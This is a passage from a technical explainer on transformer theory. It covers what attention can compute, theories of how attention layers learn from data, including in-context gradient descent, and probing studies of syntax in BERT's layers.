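With two hops, the model in the first experiment passed only at size 8, and with three hops it never passed. C-RASP's prediction of failure counted as correct on both tasks, but the reason behind it is doubtful. The prediction rests on the claim that transformers can't look things up by content, and the one-hop result shows that they can. The model seems to have trouble learning to chain several look-ups together.

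### What counting costs

Earlier work proved that C-RASP programs, which use only uniform attention, can imitate any left-to-right softmax transformer that has no position vectors and uses fixed precision for everything except the sums inside attention, which must be exact. Altabaa and colleagues proved that the imitation can require an exponentially larger program, so content-based attention may still be useful, though the earlier results had seemed to make it unnecessary.

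The task begins with 2^m pairs, each with an m-bit key and a value of 1 or −1. Every possible key appears once. The model then receives one of the keys as a query and has to return its value.

With m = 10 there are 1,024 pairs and 2^1,024 ways to assign their values. A C-RASP program has to count the pairs before it reaches the query. If two assignments led to the same counts, the program would answer each query the same way for both, although the correct answers differ for at least one query. So each assignment needs its own combination of counts. Each count is a whole number from 0 to 1,024, so s counts allow at most 1,025^s combinations, and s must be at least 103. With m = 20 the program needs more than 52,000 counts.

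One softmax head can do the task with vectors of length m + 2, which is 12 numbers for m = 10. If each key is a list of 1s and −1s, the dot product of query and key is largest for the right key and falls by 2 for every bit that differs. The scores can be scaled so that each differing bit divides the attention weight by 30. For m = 10, ten of the wrong keys differ in one bit, 45 differ in two, and so on. All 1,023 wrong keys together get only about 0.39 times the weight of the right one, so the sign of the head's output is the correct value.

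Trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. With softmax attention, every run reached 100 per cent accuracy for m between 2 and 6. With uniform attention, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent at m = 6, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of that failure may come from training, because even the four-layer model with uniform attention and vectors of length 256 scored only about 55 per cent on 64 pairs.

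A similar counting argument applies to linear attention, a variant in Solar Open 2 that uses less compute and compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size set of numbers. In *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms*, Ye (2026) considers a task in which the network reads a list of n whole numbers, each between 1 and n, and must then return whichever one is requested. There are n^n possible lists, so a linear-attention network has to store at least n log₂ n bits across all its layers, or 10,240 bits for n = 1,024. One layer of softmax attention can do the task with a size that grows only like a power of log n.

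Chaining look-ups also requires depth, even with softmax attention. Ye recounts a result by Chen, Peng and Wu about a task that applies L functions in turn, each depending on the result of the one before. A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve it with a size that grows like a power of log n, but with L layers the size has to grow like a power of n.

### Failures of learning

Parity is the most revealing task in the test. Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP and sensitivity all predicted that the transformers would fail, and they did, even on strings of 8 bits. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training sets held 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times on average. Memorising the 256 answers would have been enough, but accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent in the five runs, hardly better than guessing.

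A theorem about what one model can do at every length cannot explain this. The failure must come from training, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. But sensitivity does not explain why the transformers failed to compute the parity of bits at two or three positions specified in the input, since few bits affect the answer. They did learn the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions, though at sizes of 64 and above at most one run in 25 succeeded. Analyses of gradient descent address such failures more directly.

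Training also depends on how the model encodes position, and none of the seven theories accounts for this. On longer inputs, one-hop induction worked with encodings based on the distance between tokens. Looking up a symbol by its position worked with the 2017 transformer's sine and cosine encoding if the positions stayed within the first 20. Checking one type of bracket at unlimited depth worked only without position encoding, in one of five runs of one configuration. That success still fits C-RASP well, whose bracket-counting program doesn't use positions. The first experiment, which used a different encoding and trained the model separately at each size, passed the same task only up to size 64.

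### Pretrained models and reasoning

With reasoning off, the five pretrained models were reliable at size 128 on only two kinds of task, checking whether all bits are 1s and whether a graph contains an edge. They failed majority and simple look-ups by position, which the small transformers had learned, but passed the edge task, which the small transformers had failed without extra help. If all these models share the same basic architecture, the differences must come from things like size, training data and how they split text into tokens. The five models date from 2024 to March 2026, so newer ones may do better.

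Altabaa and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. It then solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity and three-hop induction, but not the bracket tasks, binary addition or one of the look-up tasks. The bracket failures probably had more to do with the answer format, which required listing every symbol that could legally follow each bracket. Between 3 and 25 per cent of answers ran out of tokens, depending on how the test presented the numbers, but excluding them would not have changed any grade.

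Reasoning changes what a transformer can compute, because the model runs all its layers again for every token it writes and can use earlier tokens to store intermediate results. Theorists have proved that a transformer can simulate any computation if it writes enough intermediate steps. All seven theories describe a single pass, so GPT-5's success at parity doesn't contradict the ones in which parity is hard.

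## What attention layers learn from data

In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers could not learn parity even on strings of 8 bits, although parameters that compute it exist. A theory of training must explain such failures as well as the successes. Existing theories cover only very small models or the first steps of training, and mostly artificial data. Researchers have compared two of the results below with language models trained on ordinary text. A theory of how word associations form matched these models well early in training, but the idea that models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent matched them poorly.

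### Why the loss is not convex

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The loss of an attention layer doesn't have this shape, partly because each score multiplies query weights by key weights. Suppose a layer has one query weight *a* and one key weight *b*, and the ideal score is 1, so the loss is (*ab* − 1)². The loss is 0 at *a* = *b* = 1 and at *a* = *b* = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at *a* = *b* = 0. A bowl can't rise between two lowest points. The slope at *a* = *b* = 0 is also zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves.

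Softmax is the other cause. When one score is far above the rest, the loss is nearly flat, even if that score belongs to the wrong token. Vaswani and colleagues divided scores by √*d* to counteract this effect. Suppose a head should put all its weight on one of two tokens, and the loss is the square of the weight it puts on the other. If the wrong token scores 10 higher, the loss is four times as large as when the scores are equal, but the slope is about 2,750 times smaller.

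### Selecting tokens by maximum margin

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, worked out where gradient descent leads in a simple case. They trained a single query vector to classify texts and kept the keys and values fixed. This setup resembles the use of BERT's classification token, an extra token at the start of the input whose final vector is used to label the whole text. In each training text, one token's value pushes the output furthest towards the right label, and the loss falls as attention moves to that token. The loss never reaches its lower limit, because softmax never gives one token all the weight, so the best query keeps getting longer.

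It grows in the same direction as the solution of a support vector machine, an older classification method that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Here the gap, or margin, is the smallest amount by which a useful token's score exceeds that of any other token in the same text.

For example, let the useful token have the key (2, 1) and the others the keys (0, 1) and (2, 0). With a query (*p*, *q*), the useful token's score leads the other two scores by 2*p* and *q* respectively. Among queries of length 10, the smaller lead is greatest at about (4.5, 8.9), where both leads are 8.9 and the other tokens together get 0.026 per cent of the weight. With the diagonal query (7.1, 7.1), the leads are 14.1 and 7.1, and the other tokens get 0.085 per cent. When queries are long, almost all the leftover weight goes to the other token with the highest score, so widening the smallest lead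 helps most.

Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that the best query of each length approaches this direction as the length grows. Their guarantee for gradient descent is weaker. If all the less useful tokens in a text are equally useful, gradient descent makes the query grow without limit from any starting point, but their proof that it grows in the best direction covers only a single training text. In general, gradient descent can lead a head to select tokens that are more useful than their closest competitors but not the most useful in the text.

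A query that grows without limit turns soft attention into hard attention, which gives some support to theories that assume hard attention. But real training stops after a finite number of steps, and the growth slows as the attention weight left on other tokens shrinks.

### Finding the one token that matters

Tarzanagh's team fixed the values, but a real attention head has to learn what to look for and what to read from it at the same time. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that requires both. Each input consists of L random vectors, and a single vector at a random position determines the answer. That vector's mean is shifted along an unknown direction k\*, which distinguishes it from the others. The answer is the vector's component along another unknown direction v\*, plus noise. Judging the sentiment of the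 second of two sentences is similar, since a model has to find the right word and then determine whether it is positive.

A linear model gives each position fixed weights, so it can't follow a token that moves around. Suppose there is no noise, the answers have variance 0.5, and every position is equally likely. The best linear model then has an expected squared error of

0.5 − 0.25/(L − 0.5)

The best linear model has an error of 0 for one token, 0.33 for two, 0.47 for ten and 0.4975 for a hundred. Always answering 0 gives an error of 0.5, so on long inputs the best linear model is only slightly better than that.

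Attention handles the task easily if its query points along k\*. In 400 dimensions, the informative token then scores about 14 and most others score between −2 and 2, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on the informative token.

To analyse training, Marion and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that acts on each score separately. They proved that gradient descent then recovers k\* and v\*, apart from a harmless change of sign, from almost every starting point in a particular set. The proof assumes unlimited data and a starting point in this set. The set depends on the unknown directions, so nobody could deliberately start in it. But a random start is close to the set, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. In simulations, random starts worked when the scale of the scores shrank during training, but not reliably when it stayed fixed.

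In *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, Dohmatob (2025) restored the softmax, derived an exact formula for the error, and proved that, under broad conditions, gradient descent converges to the right directions. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) compared softmax with linear attention, which is still not a linear model because it multiplies tokens together. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error, but linear attention does not. With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal but still consistently outperforms linear attention. At least for tasks in which a single token matters, this result gives a reason to prefer softmax, which Ma and Ying's symmetry argument did not.

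The theory is only loosely linked to real language. Marion's team found that a full transformer layer trained on the artificial task aligned its weights with k\* and v\*. They also gave simple sentiment sentences to pretrained transformers, and a linear classifier could predict the answer from the classification token's vector in the hidden layers. This shows that the information reaches that token, but not that the heads retrieve it in the way the theory describes.

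### From position to meaning

A head can attend to a token because of its position or its content. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) asked which a layer learns when both would help. Their texts have two tokens, each represented by a random Gaussian vector. The target output mixes the two tokens, partly by a fixed rule and partly by a rule that depends on their content. In the main example, the fixed rule has 30 per cent of the weight and combines 0.6 of each token with 0.4 of the other. The layer trained on this task has one head, uses the same weights for queries and keys, and leaves the values unchanged.

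Cui and colleagues let the number of training texts and the length of the token vectors grow together, and calculated the training loss at its minima. They found two minima that matter. At the positional minimum, the layer's weights line up with the position vectors and ignore the direction that determines the content rule, while at the semantic minimum they line up with that direction and ignore position. The positional minimum is lower when there are few texts per dimension. Past a critical ratio of texts to dimensions, the semantic minimum becomes lower and the error on new texts drops noticeably. The more the target depends on position, the more data it takes to reach this point.

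They also compared attention with a much simpler layer that learns one fixed table of mixing weights. The simpler layer did better as long as attention relied on position. Attention overtook it only at or beyond the critical ratio, so on this task attention's flexibility is a disadvantage until there is enough data.

The sudden change is in where the loss is lowest, and training may not reach that point. In the main simulations, gradient descent reached the semantic minimum because Cui's team started it at the correct answer. From random starts, it ended at either minimum or got stuck somewhere else. The calculation also relies on an unproved assumption that a related algorithm converges, although the calculation's predictions agreed well with simulations in 1,000 dimensions. The model's words are independent of each other, so we can't use it to estimate how much ordinary text a language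 model needs before it makes the same switch.

### How word associations form

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, made the opposite compromise. They allowed any text and trained all the layers together, but analysed only the beginning of training. Their transformer has residual connections, position information and left-to-right attention, but no MLPs, and it gives every word in the vocabulary its own coordinate.

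If all the weights start near zero, the output matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions of the next word, grows first. The value matrices affect the predictions only through the output matrix, so they grow after it, and the query and key weights grow after both. Im and colleagues proved that each matrix is at first close to a fixed table of word statistics multiplied by a growing factor. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factors are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the values, and 0.00000002 for the queries and keys.

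The tables combine three kinds of statistics. The simplest records which word directly follows which. If "red" makes up 1 per cent of a text, "ball" follows it 5 per cent of the time, and the vocabulary has 3,000 words, the entry for "red" and "ball" is

0.01 × (0.05 − 1/3,000) ≈ 0.0005

Another table measures how interchangeable two words are by comparing the words that come before them, and links "happy" with "sad". The last table measures how often one word appears anywhere before another in a text, and links "fish" with "pond". The output matrix begins as the table of direct successors, and the value matrices combine it with the table of earlier words. The query and key weights draw on all three tables, so that each word attends to earlier words that help predict what comes next.

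These statistics don't explain grammatical agreement. In the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, they could link "cabinet" with a later "is" just as well as "keys" with a later "are".

Im's team tested the theory on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The theorem's conditions hold for this model for only about five steps, but the predicted weights matched the actual ones for far longer, with a cosine that never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times as high, all the cosines were still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, roughly the difference between guessing among 3,000 words and guessing among 210.

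Im's team then looked at Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 24 layers, several heads per layer and MLPs. They couldn't read associations between words directly from its weights, so they compared correlations between words with those predicted from 100,000 web texts. The match was very strong at the start in every layer, except for attention in the first one. It weakened over the first 512 training steps, beginning with the earlier layers. This is good evidence that the theory describes how a real language model starts to learn, but not that it explains the abilities the model develops later. The team acknowledges that the early associations change the model's output only slightly.

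### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without the parameter changes that occur in training. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how one head of linear attention could do this for linear regression.

Each example is a token that holds an input *x* and its answer *y*. The test token holds its own input and a 0 in place of the answer. The head uses *x* as both query and key, and −*y* as the value. It multiplies its output by η/N, where η is a learning rate and N is the number of examples, and the residual connection adds the result to the token. The test token's second entry therefore changes by

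−(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_test)

A linear model W that starts at 0 becomes (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ after one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. Its prediction for the test input is the expression above with the opposite sign, so multiplying the entry by −1 gives that prediction.

The layer updates the examples in the same way, so each example keeps only the part of its answer that the model does not yet predict. Another identical layer can then take another step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the test input is 3, the right answer is 6, and η is 0.2. The head takes keys and values only from the two examples, because the test token must not serve as an example.

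| Layers applied | Entry for x = 1 | Entry for x = 2 | Entry for test x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

In the first layer, the test entry changes by −0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = −3. Each layer halves the remaining error, as each step of gradient descent would.

Such a construction shows only that suitable weights exist. von Oswald and colleagues also trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems, and it learned essentially the same weights, apart from a change of scale. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not change the loss. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Later theorems explain this agreement. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*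 (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) recounts a proof that a simplified transformer trained on random regression problems learns to fit linear functions in context.

Networks that are more like language models match gradient descent less closely. Trained networks with several linear attention layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Ordinary text doesn't pair each input with its answer in one token, so von Oswald's team also tried putting them in separate tokens. A two-layer network then appeared to copy each answer into the token before it and take one gradient step. The team could train this network only with softmax in the first layer. A standard transformer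 layer, with softmax and layer normalisation, matched gradient descent less closely.

### Whether language models learn this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these experiments trained transformers on the same kind of problem that later appeared in the prompt. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges without that kind of training. Even if a transformer can carry out gradient descent, it may not do so after training on text.

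Some of their arguments concern the weights. For LLaMa-7B, a language model with token vectors of length 4,096, the construction would need query and key matrices in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weak, because rotating the token vectors and the matrices together would fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes. Von Oswald's team also point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. The objection about the factor η/N is better, because the factor depends on the number of examples and the construction doesn't specify how a model would adjust it.

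Shen and colleagues also note that the order of the examples changes a language model's answers considerably, but makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, yet LLaMa was even more sensitive to it. Sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent but not something similar, because stacked copies of the construction can also depend on order in a left-to-right model, where later examples can't affect how the model processes earlier ones.

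Their most direct test gave LLaMa between one and eight examples, either in its prompt or as training data for gradient descent. They compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. The two methods agreed less than two prompts containing the same examples in a different order. Learning from the prompt was also usually more accurate. When sorting news stories by topic, gradient descent reached 42 per cent accuracy with 8 examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent.

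That is good evidence against the claim that prompting a model is equivalent to training it further on the same examples. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald's proposal, in which gradient descent acts on a small model implicit in the computation. Shen's team tried to test this by training only the value matrix of one layer, and still found a gap. But they acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for the implicit model, and that a claim about all models and all tasks may have been too strong a target. Von Oswald's team expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The construction is therefore a good explanation of small networks trained on regression, but neither team showed that a pretrained language model uses it.

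### What the training data must contain

If a task depends on how pairs of tokens affect each other, the training data must be varied enough to separate those effects. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) studies tasks in which each token's output is a sum of effects from all tokens, and each effect depends only on the types of the two tokens. Simple models of how genes activate one another have this form.

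One layer of linear attention can represent such a task with a number of parameters proportional to the square of the number of types. A linear fully connected network also needs separate weights for every pair of positions. With 20 types and 100 positions, attention needs roughly 400 parameters and the fully connected network needs roughly 4 million. Ustaomeroglu and Qu proved that gradient descent brings attention's training error to zero if the counts of the different types vary independently enough from one text to the next. If two types always appeared equally often, it would be impossible to tell from the data which of them caused an effect.

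*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) proves that, for functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, the number of examples sufficient for learning grows with the logarithm of the input length. Going from 1,000 bits to a million only doubles that logarithmic factor. Experiments with transformers showed similar growth.

This bound assumes that training finds parameters that fit the examples, but gradient descent can fail to find a function even when there is enough data to identify it. The bound covers the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions, yet in tests by Altabaa and colleagues, most training runs failed to learn this function on long strings.

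A large number of short examples doesn't guarantee success on long texts either. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives bounds that cover both the number of training strings and their length. It studies fixed-precision transformers without position vectors, like those of Li and Cotterell. As such a network reads a string, it behaves like a machine that passes through a limited number of stages and never returns to an earlier one. If two of these networks agree on every string up to some length C, they have already shown all their possible behaviour, so they also agree on all longer strings.

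One example is the task of detecting whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No 14-letter string can, so a training set of such strings, however large, would contain no examples where the answer is "yes". Only about one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings contains every letter, compared with 78 per cent of random 60-letter strings.

The general bound works in the same way. With an alphabet of *s* letters, training strings of length K and N examples, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

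1 / (N × P(K, C))

where P(K, C) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. With two letters and C = 10, this chance is 1/1,024 for strings of length 10 and 0.59 for strings of length 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Any further increase in length saves less than a factor of two, and more examples become the better use of extra data.

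Henry and colleagues trained transformers on this alphabet task and two others, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings did sharply reduce the number of examples needed, and more complex tasks needed both more strings and longer ones. The transformer's size mattered less than the theory predicted.

The theorem covers any network that fits all the training strings, with a better bound for a learner that draws random parameters until it finds a set that fits. It doesn't analyse gradient descent. To stay close to the theorem's setting, the experiments kept only runs with perfect training accuracy. The bounds also include constants that depend on the number of values the network can store, and at ordinary precision these constants are too large for the bounds to predict how many examples a real model needs.

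## What probes find in BERT's layers

The theories of training cover very small models or the first training steps of larger ones, so they don't explain what the token vectors of a fully trained BERT contain. Researchers study this with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a network whose parameters stay fixed.

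### A probing experiment step by step

Suppose we want to know whether the vectors in BERT-base's fifth layer distinguish nouns from verbs. We take sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, run them through BERT, and store the vector of 768 numbers that layer 5 produces for each word. When BERT splits a word into pieces, we can average their vectors. We then train a classifier to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and test it on new sentences.

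For each label, the simplest classifier has 768 weights and a constant. It takes the dot product of each label's weights with the word's vector, adds that label's constant, and picks the label with the highest total. With 20 labels, it has 20 × 769 = 15,380 parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million.

BERT's parameters stay frozen while the probe is trained. Otherwise training would adapt BERT's vectors to the linguists' labels, and a good score could reflect what BERT learned from those labels rather than from filling in blanks during pretraining.

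The score also needs a baseline, because a classifier can get many labels right from the word alone. "The," for example, is always an article. Researchers therefore train the same probe on layer 0, which holds the vectors that BERT starts from before any attention. Only the improvement over layer 0 is evidence that a layer encodes context. Even a large improvement shows only that the property can be decoded from the layer, not that BERT uses it.

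### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) puts a range of linguistic tasks into one format, called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of a sentence and predicts a label for them. In "Atmosphere is always fun", it might receive only the vectors for "Atmosphere" and "fun", and have to label "Atmosphere" as the subject. Any information it uses about the words in between must already be in those two vectors.

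The probe first multiplies each vector by a learned matrix. It then takes a weighted average within each stretch, joins the two averages together, and passes the result through a two-layer MLP, which gives a probability for every label. Eight of the tasks later became a standard set for BERT:

| Task | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | The class of a word | "brand": noun |
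| Constituents | The type of a phrase | "is a global brand": verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words | "Atmosphere" and "fun": subject |
| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney": organisation |
| Semantic roles | The part someone plays in an event | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": the one who pushes |
| Proto-roles | Finer attributes of that part | "Mary" in the same sentence: aware of pushing |
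| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and a later "it": yes |
| Relations | How two things are connected in the world | "pressure" and "burst": cause and effect |

BERT and three other models did much better than context-free word vectors on the grammatical tasks, but the improvement on tasks about meaning was comparatively small.

### The order of the layers

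*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used these eight tasks to find where in BERT each kind of information appears. Older language software worked in a fixed sequence, from parts of speech to meaning, and the paper tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar one.

They measured this in two ways. One lets the probe choose its layers. Instead of a single layer's vector for token i, the probe receives a mixture of all of them:

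hᵢ = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ hᵢ^(ℓ)

Here hᵢ^(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a learned scale, and the shares s_ℓ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Training sets the shares together with the rest of the probe. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer number weighted by these shares, Σ_ℓ ℓ·s_ℓ. A probe with shares of 0.2 for layer 4, 0.5 for layer 5 and 0.3 for layer 6 has a centre of gravity of 5.1.

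The other measure tracks how much each added layer helps. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

Σ_ℓ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

The sums start at layer 1. If the scores for layers 0 to 3 of a three-layer network are 80, 88, 92 and 93, the gains are 8, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×1)/13, or about 1.5.

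In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. Entities fitted less neatly, because the probes labeled many of them correctly after one layer but kept improving on others until much later layers. For proto-roles and relations, the probes spread their weight almost evenly across the network.

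The probe identified 89 per cent of parts of speech correctly at layer 0, where it had no context. The expected layer leaves these out, so the early value for parts of speech describes only the small remainder that needs context.

The two measures also locate the tasks in different layers. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough for many examples, while the hard ones take more layers. The evidence therefore supports the order of the tasks better than any claim that a particular layer handles a particular task.

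Individual sentences don't always follow the order. One test sentence says a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", meaning he played very well against the city's team. In BERT-base, the probes for the lowest layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Tenney and colleagues show on a poster about the work that by layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified it as the thing smoked, and that between layers 3 and 7 the label changed from place to organisation. In a sentence about the television network China Today, the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. They switched to a proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and to an organisation in layers 4 and 5.

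The order in which the labels change is consistent with BERT using the role of "toronto" to correct its entity type, but doesn't establish that it did. The labels come from separately trained probes, and the team chose sentences that looked ambiguous. Testing the explanation would require changing the information about the role and checking whether the entity label changes too.

### Challenges to the order

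BERT may need more layers for coreference than for parts of speech simply because coreference often connects words that are far apart, while a part of speech belongs to a single word. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this on BERT-base with all the tasks except parts of speech. They measured each example's context length, from the start of its first span of text to the end of its last. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

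An uneven mix of lengths can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, and that entities have 3 and 6. Dependencies come earlier at either length. But if 90 per cent of the dependencies are long and 90 per cent of the entities are short, the averages are 4.7 for dependencies and 3.3 for entities. Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies came before entities in every range of context lengths, but after them when the test used only dependencies of length 9 or more and entities of length 3 to 5.

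Varying the mix of lengths for each task can produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks. This seriously undermines reading the original order as a fact about BERT alone. But the order isn't arbitrary, because 96 per cent of the 5,040 possible orders never occurred, even with extreme mixes of lengths.

Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn also disputed the result in 2022. Penn returned to the question in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026), which describes the core objection that it is unclear whether a probe has found a property in BERT's vectors or learned it from the labels. Researchers had introduced control tasks in 2019 to help distinguish these possibilities.

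Liu and colleagues compare the directions of token vectors with their lengths, without using probes. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four left-to-right models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function word or a content word was as high as 0.8, and it weakened in later layers.

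Replacing the strongest repelling vectors in BERT's first layer with zeros reduced accuracy at labelling parts of speech to 7 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when the same number of random vectors were replaced. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell much less. This supports an early role for grammar, but it is weak evidence about where BERT computes how the words in a sentence fit together, because a word like "the" can be recognised as a function word without the rest of the sentence.

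### The structural probe

Edge probing tests one link at a time, between two words the researcher supplies. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether BERT's vectors contain a sentence's whole parse tree. In this tree, each word except the main one is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, by way of "to", "ran" and "chef". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart, because the chef was out of food.

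The structural probe consists of a single matrix B, the same for every sentence. It multiplies the vectors of two words by B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in the trees. For each sentence of n words, it reduces

(1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

To rebuild the tree of a new sentence, the researcher connects all the words with the shortest possible set of links. The main score is the percentage of links that are right, whatever their direction. Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences with trees drawn by linguists:

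| Vectors | Links right (%) | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| ELMo layer 0, then an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

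ELMo is an older language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The baselines are good evidence that the probe can't build trees from just any vectors, because it did not score well on an untrained recurrent layer with the same size and form as ELMo's trained one. But all the baseline vectors come from ELMo, and there is no untrained transformer, which would be the fairest comparison for BERT.

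A similar probe estimated each word's depth in the tree from the squared length |Bhᵢ|². In layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the topmost word 90 per cent of the time.

The trees are also encoded in relatively few dimensions. BERT-large produces 1,024-dimensional vectors, but using B to project them into more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the trees.

The blog post applies the probe to sentences like the one about the keys to the cabinet, with more and more nouns between the subject and its verb. The resulting trees contain mistakes, but the subject and verb stay close together in them. This holds even when the verb doesn't agree with the subject in number, so the probe isn't just matching singular with singular.

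*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes have two weaknesses: they tend to link words that are close together in the sentence, and they do poorly on deeply nested structures.

### Why squared distances

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, then found a mathematical reason. Ordinary distances can't reproduce most trees. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the others, so the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents. This is impossible because once two of them are on opposite sides of the verb, the third can't be opposite both.

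With squared distances, every tree fits. The trick is to give each link its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and to place each word one unit from the word above it. For part of the sentence about the chef, this gives:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Getting from "was" to "store" takes four unit steps at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is 4, which is also the number of links. A tree with n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Random directions would work almost as well, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore build a rough copy of the tree by placing each word a random unit step from the word above it, without any information about the rest of the tree.

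The theorem explains why the format is convenient, but it applies to nonsense trees as well as grammatical ones, so it gives no reason to expect BERT to learn the format. BERT also matches the format only approximately. The average squared length of a link should be 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of grammatical link.

The same vectors distinguish the meanings of a word. Coenen's team averaged BERT-base's vectors for each sense of a word and assigned every new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This scored 71.1, a record at the time, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The score rose steadily through the layers. A trained projection to 128 dimensions kept the full score, so the team suggests that grammar and meaning occupy separate parts of each vector. This is weak evidence, because a random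 projection to 128 dimensions lost less than two points.

### How trees build up across layers

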